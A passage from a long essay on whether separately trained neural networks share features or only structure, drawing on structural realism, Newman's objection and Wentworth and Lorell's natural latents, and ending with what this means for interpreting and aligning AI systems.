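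Stability doesn't prove that a model has units either. Principal component analysis, for instance, generally finds the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not the model uses them. A useful control is to repeat the procedure on an untrained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, although automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. So the features that recur in the trained GPT-2 reflect something it learned, which high description scores alone would not have shown.

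*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and activations if both reconstruct the data with little error and some further conditions hold. When two dictionaries disagree, at least one of these conditions must have failed, but the theorem doesn't show which. The low-error condition is doubtful in practice, since the TopK dictionaries in the table leave 10–14% of the variance unexplained.

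A more informative test would examine how the data are distributed within a region where features are unstable. If the model has discrete units there, inputs that activate only one unit should lie along a few fixed directions, regardless of the dictionary used. If the model represents something continuous, the inputs should spread out smoothly, and any particular set of directions would be partly arbitrary. In the artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true directions by clustering the points where only one unstable feature was active. They leave recovering individual features from such regions in real models to future work.

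A smooth shape might not show whether a model represents one continuous quantity or several separate features. Lan and colleagues describe how features for the months of the year form a circle in several language models. The circle might reflect one continuous quantity instead of twelve units, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated features into a few dimensions.

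To help decide between these explanations, researchers could push a representation along a learned direction and along random directions in the same region, then compare the effects on the model's output. If a few directions had distinct effects and mixtures of them only blended those effects, that would be good evidence that later layers process those directions as units. If the effects changed gradually from one direction to the next, the boundaries between features would probably come from the dictionary rather than the model.

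## Structural realism and the objection that structure says too little

A dictionary of features can reconstruct a network's activations well even if its entries match nothing that the network treats as a unit. Philosophers of science face a similar problem, because past theories made accurate predictions while describing things that don't exist. Structural realists respond by trusting the relations in a successful theory and withholding judgment about the things related. Their position is the closest in philosophy to the structural reading, and it faces the serious objection that a claim about structure alone may have almost no content.

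### Successful theories of things that don't exist

Scientific realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) attacked an ambitious version of this view. Convergent realists hold that theories in a mature science are approximately true and getting truer, that their central terms refer to real things, and that each new theory preserves the relations and apparent referents of the one before.

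Laudan answered with a list of successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance chemists thought burning released), caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether (a supposed medium for light). Theories that referred to real things could also fail. Atoms exist, but eighteenth-century atomic theory did so badly that most chemists abandoned it.

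Philosophers often use this list for a pessimistic induction, arguing that because many successful theories described things that don't exist, our current theories probably do too. The list also supports a narrower conclusion, more useful here, that a theory's success alone doesn't show that its entities are real.

John Worrall replied in 1989 that something does survive when theories change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) recounts his main example, the theory of light. Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in a solid ether and worked out how much of it a surface reflects. For light vibrating at right angles to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, the height of the reflected wave is sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) times that of the incoming wave, where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues into the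 material, both measured from the perpendicular.

For light passing from air into ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the ratio is about 0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of the energy. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory gives the same formula, but the height of the wave is the strength of an electric field instead of the movement of an ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure.

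The equations survived only within limits. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson, 2017) points out that they fail for very intense light and hold only for certain materials. Similarly, a map fitted between language models can work on one kind of question and fail badly on another.

Categories can survive a change of theory, as equations can. Chemists who believed in phlogiston classed burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as one kind of process, and treated the smelting of ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this arrangement and dropped phlogiston. In the terms used for networks, the two theories shared a partition of processes but disagreed about the entity behind it.

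### Knowing only structure, or there being only structure

In 1998 James Ladyman distinguished two versions of structural realism. Epistemic structural realists hold that structure is all we can know about the unobservable world, though that world may contain objects with natures of their own. Ontic structural realists hold that there is nothing more to know, because the world is fundamentally structure. In milder versions of the ontic view, objects exist but depend on the relations they stand in.

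The structural reading of neural networks resembles the epistemic version of structural realism. On this reading, networks may share features, but the evidence doesn't show that they do. On an ontic version, a network would contain no features, only an arrangement of inputs that different dictionaries divide up in different ways. Similarity scores can't support this stronger claim, because a score that ignores rotations has the same value whether or not the network has privileged axes. The neurons inside a transformer's blocks are also a likely counterexample, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes its axis special.

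Neural networks also differ from the case that epistemic structural realism describes. Henri Poincaré, in whose work Worrall found the idea, wrote of real objects that nature would hide from us forever. Researchers, however, can read every weight in a network and change any activation, so the limits of similarity scores are limits of one method, and other methods may overcome them.

### How far the comparison with theories holds

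The natural way to apply structural realism to neural networks is to compare relations among inputs to Fresnel's equations, and features to the ether. Two networks can represent the same pictures as similar while their dictionaries contain different features, just as Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories give the same amount of light reflected by glass but describe light differently.

The biggest problem with this mapping is timing. Maxwell's theory replaced Fresnel's after decades of further experiments, any of which could have overturned the equations. The networks in these comparisons were mostly built around the same time and trained on overlapping collections of human-made pictures and text. Two students who learned from the same textbook will also agree, but their agreement is little evidence that the textbook is right. A no-miracles argument for networks would need to rule out overlapping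 training data as the explanation for their agreement.

The closest parallel to a succession of theories is the comparison between older and newer language models. In the newer models, agreement with a vision model kept rising as the models improved by some measures of ability, but not by others. This is much weaker evidence of lasting structure than an equation that survives a change of theory.

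The other half of the mapping is also doubtful, because networks don't discard all of their features. Some realists answer Laudan by believing only in the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depended on. Philip Kitcher, for example, says that no sensible realist should think a theory's success justifies its idle parts. A similar distinction seems to hold for sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, where the stable features mattered much more to the model's predictions than the unstable ones. If the features that matter most to predictions are also the ones that recur, the ether is a poor analogy for them.

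This reply becomes trivial if defenders of features count any match as a success. Some philosophers argued that "ether" had always referred to whatever causes the behaviour of light, which turned out to be the electromagnetic field. Laudan objected that this makes reference trivial, since any term introduced to explain something would then refer to whatever caused it. Feature matching carries the same risk, because every feature has a best match in another model. A match is evidence of a shared feature only if it passes a demanding threshold or a test on new data.

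Several philosophers object to both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction on the grounds that nobody knows the base rate, meaning how often theories in general are true. Networks are easier to study in this respect. Researchers can train the same network from a hundred random starts and count how often a feature appears, whereas historians can't rerun the history of science. The count applies only to networks of that kind trained on that data.

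### Newman's objection

An older problem for structural realism concerns Bertrand Russell's 1927 argument that we can infer only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that if this were true, we would know almost nothing about that world except how many things it contains.

Newman, following Russell, defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. The two relations can be completely different. In Newman's example of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, as are B and D. Four dots joined by lines in a ring have the same structure, although being joined by a line is unrelated to knowing someone.

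We can also arrange a spoon, the Moon, a sonnet and a Tuesday in a ring, by calling two of them "linked" if they are next to each other in that list or if they are the spoon and the Tuesday. So "some relation arranges these things in a ring" is true of any four things, because we can always make up such a relation by listing the right pairs.

Naming the relation makes the claim informative. Four people form six pairs, and each pair either know each other or don't, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. The table shows how many of these patterns remain possible after each claim.

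| Claim about the four people | Patterns of acquaintance still possible |
|---|---|
| Some relation or other forms a ring | 64 |
| Acquaintance forms a ring | 3 |
| Acquaintance forms a ring in the order A, B, C, D | 1 |

Comparisons between networks usually resemble the last row. Researchers specify the relation, such as distance at a given layer, and they can match representations across networks because both networks received the same inputs. Newman's objection therefore doesn't make a high CKA or mKNN score trivial.

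Knowing which input is which matters much less when there are many inputs. Among 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 pairs, so a yes-or-no relation could hold in 2^523,776 patterns. There are about 2^8,769 ways to rearrange the inputs. If every pattern were equally likely, forgetting the inputs' identities would therefore lose less than 2% of the information. This helps explain how researchers can sometimes match pictures to words without any paired examples.

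The objection does apply to looser claims. Modern structural realists often express a theory's structure by replacing each term for something unobservable with "some property". Smithson gives an example from the philosopher Grover Maxwell, a theory on which the decay of a radium atom makes a nearby Geiger counter click. In structural form, the theory becomes the claim that there are two properties such that a Geiger counter clicks whenever something has both. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out in 1985 that such a claim is automatically true if the theory's observable consequences are true and the world contains enough objects. The part about unobservable things therefore adds only their number.

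The counterpart for a network is the claim that it has "some internal property" that separates animals from vehicles. If any function of the activations counts as a property, even an untrained network has such a property, provided it gives different pictures different representations. Allowing only linear functions makes the claim less trivial when there are many more inputs than units but, as Cover's count showed, not when there are at least as many units as inputs. Kornblith and colleagues' objection to similarity scores that invertible linear maps leave unchanged is close to Newman's.

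### Restricting the relations that count

The usual reply to Newman is that made-up relations, like the one linking the spoon to the Moon, shouldn't count. Newman anticipated this reply and thought it would force Russell to treat some relations as more important than others, with no structural reason to do so. Votsis responds in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that the charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative.

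Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi tried to state the restriction more exactly by counting only properties connected by laws of nature. Smithson objects that any such restriction must not rely on claims of a kind that science has often had to withdraw, and must not bring back the theory's account of what the unobservable things are. Claims about laws have trouble meeting the first condition. For example, physicists once thought that Newton's law of gravitation held for any two bodies, but it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Smithson suggests returning to the original motivation for realism, the need to explain why theories succeed. This would rule out a relation that someone made up by listing pairs, because such a relation explains no successes.

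Both conditions have counterparts for networks. A restriction shouldn't depend on things that change from one training run to the next, such as the entries of an unstable dictionary. It also shouldn't describe the relation as "similarity of meaning", because the comparison is partly supposed to settle whether the networks share meanings. An obvious candidate restriction counts only the relations that a network uses in its computations.

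It isn't clear that distances qualify. An ordinary image classifier processes each picture separately, so the distance between a dog picture and a wolf picture plays no direct part in how it classifies either one. The next layer only computes weighted sums of each representation. As the "oui" and "yes" example showed, new weights in that layer can fully compensate for a change in the geometry.

A trained classifier does use the relation between a representation and the next layer's weights, which combine to give weighted sums. But appealing to this relation creates a dilemma for the structural reading. At the last layer, the weighted sums are the scores for the possible answers, so two networks that behave alike share them, and comparing them shows nothing beyond behaviour. At earlier layers, the weighted sums are the inputs to individual units, so two networks that share them also share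 units.

Distances still constrain a trained network. If a unit's weight vector has length s, its weighted sums for two representations a distance d apart can differ by at most s × d. Representations that are very close together therefore produce similar sums unless the weights are large.

Relations among inputs have a more direct role during training. Suppose we train only the last layer of the four-point models A and C from earlier, and a single step of gradient descent raises the dog's "animal" score by 1. The same step changes the cat's score by the inner product of the cat's and dog's representations, divided by the dog's inner product with itself. In model A, the cat's score rises by 0.8 / 1 = 0.8. In model C, where the second coordinate is four times as large, it rises by only 0.8 / 6.4 = 0.125. Both models allow the same flat cuts, but training on the dog raises the cat's score much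 more in A.

Some networks also compare representations directly. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies the representations of different words in a passage by learned matrices, then takes inner products between the results. CLIP's training objective depends on inner products between representations of pictures and captions. So inner products are often among the relations a network uses, especially in learning, and claims about them can escape Newman's objection. Researchers can test whether inner products matter in a particular trained network by intervening on them.

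Landau and Keren also emphasise use, but start from theories of what gives a mental state its content. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and in the classic versions that function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" challenges this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. On this view, the copy's states would have no content because they have no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that states can also acquire functions through learning and feedback, which would allow trained networks to have states with content. On Shea's account, content depends partly on the later processes that use a state.

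Landau and Keren suggest that Gröger and colleagues' work on chance similarity gives practical consequences to Fodor's puzzle about dogs and badly lit horses. The two problems seem different, because shuffling the captions can correct for chance agreement, but the puzzle remains even if two networks' similarity tables match perfectly.

### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers were arguing about the geometry of neural networks long before the platonic hypothesis. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a space of neural activity, and that two people share a concept if theirs occupy similar places in their respective spaces. This was meant to explain how people could share concepts without having identical brains.

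Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that two positions can be similar only within one space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same things. Brains differ in how many neurons they have and what each neuron responds to, so matching an axis in one brain to an axis in another seems to assume the shared content that Churchland wanted to explain.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) found a way to compare the spaces without matching their axes. They trained small networks to classify colours, varying the input encoding of the colours and the number of hidden units. They measured the distances among the colours in each network and correlated these distances between pairs of networks, much as representational similarity analysis does. Networks with different encodings and different numbers of units often arranged the colours in similar ways. Churchland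 took such measurements as an answer to Fodor and Lepore.

Comparing the distances between colours within each network answers the objection that spaces with different axes can't be compared. It is less convincing as evidence of shared concepts, because the networks had all learned to give the same names to the same colours, so the training labels had supplied the categories. Similar relative positions also don't guarantee the same content. If hues were evenly spaced around a circle, moving each one a single place along would preserve every distance, although red would now be where orange had been. A researcher can detect the shift by showing both networks the same red sample, but is then relying on the sample rather than the distances to identify the colour.

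Fodor and Lepore's point about content therefore holds up better than their point about axes, even against current research, with its much larger networks and better controls for chance.

### What the networks might be converging on

Landau and Keren point out that Huh and colleagues link the platonic hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that Laudan attacked. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which networks learn similar statistical models of whatever generated their data, but doesn't establish a stronger reading, on which networks uncover the structure of reality itself.

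Structural realism seems to fit the mathematics of Huh and colleagues better than convergent realism does. Convergent realists believe in a theory's entities as well as its relations, while the mathematical argument produces only a table of inner products. The argument also avoids Newman's objection because it specifies the relation, which is how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict.

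However, the named relation is a statistic of the data, and it also describes the underlying events only if observations lose no information. Huh and colleagues make this idealised assumption, and the realist conclusion depends heavily on it. For instance, if captions reflect what people find worth mentioning, a table of co-occurrences describes people's interests as well as the events.

Ramidi and Scharp break the Platonic view into five claims:

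1. Representations from different kinds of data share a structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is growing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first claim, see considerable evidence for the second, and reject the fifth. One of their arguments is that the word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are near pictures of serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. Another concerns qualities such as warmth. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so "hot" and "cold" may describe our experience more than the water.

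These arguments are good against the fifth claim but weaker against the modest reading. Stories and pictures of dragons are real and have statistics of their own, so a model of the process that generates text should include them. Huh and colleagues call their target a "statistical model of reality", which doesn't obviously commit them to treating every shared relation as fundamental.

Ramidi and Scharp give a metasemantic explanation of the shared structure, one that concerns why words and pictures have the meanings they do. When things occur together in people's experience, people produce texts and pictures in which the corresponding words and shapes occur together. The networks learn those patterns. A word like "dragon" can have meaning because it belongs to this system of patterns, even though it refers to nothing.

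Another of their examples uses the word "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their version, it applies to things that are green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Two networks could therefore place all the emeralds in their data identically, even if one would extend the category "green" to new cases and the other would extend "grue". In practice, simplicity and shared training methods probably favour "green", but those are further premises that a similarity table doesn't contain.

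*Reality and Practice* offers a reading based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this reading, categories are useful compressions held together by family resemblance: their members overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. Human practice, under physical constraints, connects pictures with language. The reading treats the geometry that networks share as a snapshot of this practice, which keeps changing. Networks that learn from the same practice could still easily pick up the same categories, but their agreement wouldn't show that the world alone determines the boundaries of those categories.

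Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, provides a scheme for sorting such views. Structural realists believe structures exist in nature and science discovers them, while structural idealists believe people impose them on experience. Eliminative structuralists think only structures exist, whereas non-eliminative structuralists accept entities but define them by their place in a structure. By these definitions, the stronger reading of the platonic hypothesis is structural realism. The Wittgensteinian reading is harder to place, because a practice depends partly on what people impose and partly on physical constraints.

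Culcu applied the scheme to five papers on machine learning and classified three as idealist and none as realist. This is very weak evidence about the field, because Culcu coded the papers alone, chose them partly for being technically accessible, and didn't include the platonic hypothesis paper, an obvious candidate for realism.

Most existing measurements fit both the realist and the practice-based readings, but the two imply different results if people's practices changed and the physical world did not. If practice shapes much of the geometry, models trained on text from different cultures or periods should differ systematically, especially for concepts such as family or crime, whereas the differences should be small if the world determines most of it. Ramidi and Scharp propose comparisons across cultures and experiments in simulated worlds, where researchers could generate pictures, sounds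 and text from known causes and check whether separately trained models recover those causes.

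## What the structural reading implies for interpreting natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies that the concepts inside an advanced AI system will largely be ones people already have. On the structural reading, the similarity of trained networks is weaker support for this than it looks. But Wentworth and David Lorell have a mathematical argument that doesn't use similarity scores. Under its conditions, two learners share categories, at least in the sense of partitions.

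### Three claims in one hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries.

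Any of these could be true without the others. A wire's resistance summarises everything about the wire that affects the rest of the circuit, but a learner with no use for circuits may never represent it. Two vision models trained on the same photographs might both learn to detect traces of image compression, and so converge on something few people have a concept for.

The comparisons between networks mainly test convergence, and mostly convergence on relations among inputs rather than on summaries. The study of recurring dimensions in vision models is some evidence for human-compatibility. The case for abstractability comes from physics. In a gas, a small uncertainty about the molecules' positions grows until nobody can predict them, which is why only a few quantities, such as the total energy, matter far away. Similarly, billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled on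 a slope, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets consistent results.

Wentworth proposed simulating physical systems in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether people recognise it. His eventual goal was an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and presents them in a standard form, "like a thermometer for abstractions".

### Where interpretability comes in

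People care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum states, so an AI system meant to act on human values needs something corresponding to those concepts. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that the natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would "dramatically simplify AI and AI alignment in particular", partly because researchers could then specify human concepts precisely.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) considers the opposite case, in which an advanced AI's concepts are "utterly alien". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, thinks this will happen. Wentworth gave it a probability of about 10–20% but agrees that it would be disastrous. Interpretability would then offer at best "weak correlative heuristics which won't generalize well", and better tools wouldn't fix the problem.

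If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a translation into the AI system's terms that is faithful, robust and not too long. Length matters because a very long translation would have to be specified with great precision and might not fit in the system. Robustness is demanding because a translation fitted to data can be accurate on every input that researchers test and still fail once a powerful system starts changing the world.

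### Two conditions and a short proof

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob may explain their observations with different latents, which are variables in their models that they don't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related.

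The answer involves two conditions:

- Mediation: given the value of the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one reveals nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: one can compute the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose a dealer secretly chooses between two decks, one containing only hearts and diamonds and the other only clubs and spades. The dealer draws a card, puts it back, shuffles and draws again. The choice of deck is a natural latent for the suits of the two cards, X₁ and X₂, because either card reveals the deck, and once the deck is known, knowing the first suit doesn't help predict the second.

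The central result is that if Bob's latent L satisfies mediation and Alice's latent M satisfies redundancy, then L determines M. In the exact case, the proof takes four steps:

1. By redundancy, M equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂), so the two functions always give the same value.
2. Fix a value of L. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
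3. Let p be the probability that M has some particular value m. Independence makes the probability that both functions give m equal to p × p. But they always agree, so this probability is also p.
4. Since p² = p, p is either 0 or 1. Once L is fixed, M therefore has only one possible value.

If M is continuous, the same steps work for the probability that M falls in any given range. If L and M are both natural latents, the result applies in both directions, so each determines the other.

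Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't reveal anything more about it. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if it can be computed from X₁. The same argument with X₂ shows that it must also be computable from X₂, which is the other half of redundancy.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation determines the value of some common quantity and the two are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

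### What two natural latents share

A natural latent with discrete values divides the possible observations into groups, and every natural latent for the same pair of observations gives the same groups. In the card example, there are 15 ways to partition the four suits, but only the division into red and black is a natural latent. Alice might still label the groups 0 and 1 while Bob labels them "up" and "down".

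This is categorical convergence on a partition, and it doesn't depend on geometry. Bob's model could place hearts next to clubs and far from diamonds, and the natural latent would still separate red from black. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on categories without agreeing on distances, the reverse of what the evidence from networks shows on the structural reading.

The theorem constrains continuous latents much less. If temperature is a natural latent, so is its cube. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees are evenly spaced, but their cubes, 1,000, 8,000 and 27,000, are not. With several continuous quantities, any reversible mixture of them is also a natural latent. Alice and Bob then share information, but not distances or axes, and the theorem doesn't determine where "warm" ends and "hot" begins.

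Even when the latent is discrete, the theorem doesn't determine individual features. Suppose the two halves of a document always share a language (French or English) and a topic (sport or cooking), and are otherwise independent. The natural latent then has four values, which two yes-or-no features can encode in several ways.

| Document | French? | Sport? | French or sport, but not both? |
|---|---|---|---|
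| French, sport | yes | yes | no |
| French, cooking | yes | no | yes |
| English, sport | no | yes | yes |
| English, cooking | no | no | no |

Alice could use the first two features and Bob the first and third. Both pairs identify all four kinds of document, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one, although the third feature would puzzle most people. Other observations can help separate the features. Two pages from the same website might share a language but have unrelated topics, so their natural latent would be the language alone. A learner's concepts therefore depend partly on which pairs of things it has to relate. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

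The theorem also doesn't determine how a network stores a latent. If Bob's model stores the full suit of the first card, the colour can be computed from it, but the model may have no separate variable for colour. The mapping could also be far from linear, in which case a simple probe would miss the latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appear as separate variables in many systems, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. A system with limited capacity to carry information from one part of the world to its predictions about another would save space by keeping only that variable. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition rather than a theorem.

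### Axes and parts

Defenders of natural abstractions use these definitions to answer the objection that clusters depend on the choice of space. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replied that researchers can study all possible partitions of the inputs, and their probabilities, without measuring distances. Mediation and redundancy indeed don't depend on distances, so the natural latents stay the same if someone re-encodes X₁ reversibly, for example by converting a picture from one colour system to another.

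The definitions, however, require a division into parts, and changing that division can destroy a natural latent. Suppose two thermometers in a room each show the true temperature with a small error. Either reading alone gives a fairly good estimate of the temperature. If someone instead records the sum and the difference of the readings, no information is lost, but redundancy fails because the difference contains only the errors and can't be used alone to recover the temperature.

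The usual defence is that physics supplies the parts, since things interact mainly with what is near them and no ordinary sense organ mixes signals from several distant places. This constraint is reasonable but incomplete, because physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and their positions relative to it, and each of those quantities combines several particles. So the theory doesn't need preferred axes, but it still needs at least a roughly preferred way to divide up the world.

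### What approximation costs

Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one part. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Bob's latent. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

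This guarantee can be weak. Suppose each deck is now only 90% one colour, and the dealer draws two batches of cards from the chosen deck, replacing each card. Before any draw, the uncertainty about the deck is 1 bit. The table assumes that Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly.

| Cards in each batch | Uncertainty after seeing one batch | Limit on uncertainty given Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|
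| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits | 0.086 bits |

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent nearly determines the deck when each batch has five cards, but it rules out almost nothing when each batch is a single card. The guarantee also weakens as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

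Their numerical example uses a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. For someone who has seen one batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other is 0.058 bits, which gives a guarantee of about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, so disagreements are concentrated at the boundary of the category.

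"Favours heads" isn't a natural latent for the coin, because it fails mediation. Even when we know that a coin favours heads, the first batch of flips still helps predict the second: a coin that gave 900 heads in the first will probably give about 900 in the second. The natural latent is the bias, which is continuous, so in this case the theory supports the underlying quantity but not the two-way category that people might draw on it.

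An older, looser definition lets the latent include some randomness, as long as either part is as informative about it as both parts together. Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) that whenever such a latent exists, one that can be computed from either part also exists, with a comparable error. Their proof contained an invalid step, but a computer-checked proof followed a year later. The first version of that proof allowed the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771. Later versions lowered this to 96, which would still allow a total error of 0.01 bits to become almost a full bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

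All of this assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which separately trained language models don't quite do.

### Hopes that depend on shared concepts

The hope that natural abstractions will make AI systems interpretable takes several forms, some of which require much less agreement between models than others.

| Hope | What it requires | Where the category comes from |
|---|---|---|
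| Move a tool from one model to another | A map that fits on the relevant inputs | A researcher, working on the first model |
| Find a known human concept | A boundary that labelled examples can locate | A researcher's labels |
| Read off a model's own concepts | Units or groups that don't depend on the extraction method | The model |
| Rely on a concept while a system optimises for it | Agreement on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones | Any of these |

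Under the structural reading, it should be possible to move interpretability tools between models, because this requires shared relations rather than shared categories. Probes and steering vectors have often worked after translation when researchers fitted the map between the models on inputs similar to those they later used the tool on. This could save a lot of labelling when a new model replaces an old one, but the new model still needs its own tests, especially on kinds of input that weren't used to fit the map.

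Locating a known concept from labelled examples also looks achievable. The researcher supplies the category, so the model only has to represent the distinction in an accessible way. The number of labels required is also evidence of how far the model had already narrowed down the possible concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible meanings before hearing the word.

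A similar argument applies to networks. In a layer with 1,024 units, flat cuts can divide a million pictures in more than 10^3,500 ways. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so singling out one division would take more than 11,000 labels if all were equally plausible. An approximately correct cut would need fewer, but probably many more than the 50 labelled questions that Armstrong and colleagues used to build a useful direction for correct answers. When so few labels are enough, the model's geometry must already make the distinction prominent. That is evidence for something like a natural category, although it doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers would also need to check that the distinction isn't equally prominent in the raw inputs or in an untrained network.

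The structural reading causes the most trouble for attempts to identify a model's own concepts without labels. Sparse autoencoders were meant to do roughly this, but their dictionaries change with the random seed and the sparsity rule. Similarity between models doesn't solve the problem, because a shared geometry can support many dictionaries.

Natural latents could help choose among the candidates. A researcher could take a feature from a dictionary and test whether either half of a document is enough to estimate the feature's activity across the whole document. A feature for French would probably pass, while a feature for a rare surname probably wouldn't. The researcher could then look for the set of passing features that, once known, makes the two halves closest to independent. This procedure wouldn't depend on how easy the features are to describe. It wouldn't settle how to split the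 set into individual features, and people might have no word for some of what the researcher found.

### Concepts under pressure

The most ambitious hope is to find a concept in an AI system and rely on it while the system optimises hard. Wentworth's example is "retargeting the search", finding the part of a system that searches for plans and pointing it at a chosen concept. If that concept differs even slightly from the human one, the search may find plans that fit the system's concept but not the human one.

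If an AI system and a person disagree about whether something is an apple on one picture in 1,000, a test on 100 random pictures would find no disagreement about 90% of the time. But a search through 10,000 random pictures would almost certainly find one. Natural latents don't remove this problem, because the theorem's error terms are averages over ordinary observations. One bit of uncertainty in 1% of cases adds only 0.01 bits to the average, and an optimiser might select those cases.

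*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs. These animals had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they all had to move efficiently through water. The shape also depended on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look quite different. Similarly, learners may converge on a concept because they face similar data and pressures, and may diverge when they differ in other ways.

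The essay's main evidence is an image classifier that recognises apples until barely visible noise makes it label them as toasters, along with the multi-resolution training that Fort and colleagues used to reduce such errors. The essay concludes that learners trained on internet pictures converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their design keeps answers consistent across scales.

This result undermines the assumption that agreement on ordinary data will last. It also gives some reason for optimism, because researchers can test how closely a network's concept matches the human one by attacking the network and checking whether the successful attacks look reasonable to people.

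The essay's larger subject is moral concepts. Some people think Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, learned a general and possibly natural concept of goodness. If so, handing important decisions to such systems would be safer. If the concept is merely convergent, it could agree with the human one in nearly all the cases examined so far and still fail once a system optimises strongly for it. The essay leaves open which is true.

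One defender of the hypothesis replied that the relevant pressures are close to universal, since every learner benefits from predicting well and from saving time and memory. The defender added that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if convergence required learners to have much more than that in common. Yet the same defender guessed that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction.

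Yudkowsky makes a related distinction in a reply to Wentworth. An AI system may well have a concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the environment, but Yudkowsky expects larger differences for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it. Human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

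Another commenter objected that people's values affect what they do, so a system that predicts people well should represent those values explicitly. That is a good reason to expect a capable system to contain a usable model of human values, but the commenter acknowledged that it is no reason to expect the system to adopt them. Yudkowsky suspects that getting the system to adopt human values is the larger problem, because training might fail to point a system at the intended concept even if the concept is there. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, which is partly why retargeting is attractive.

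### Different sensors and different goals

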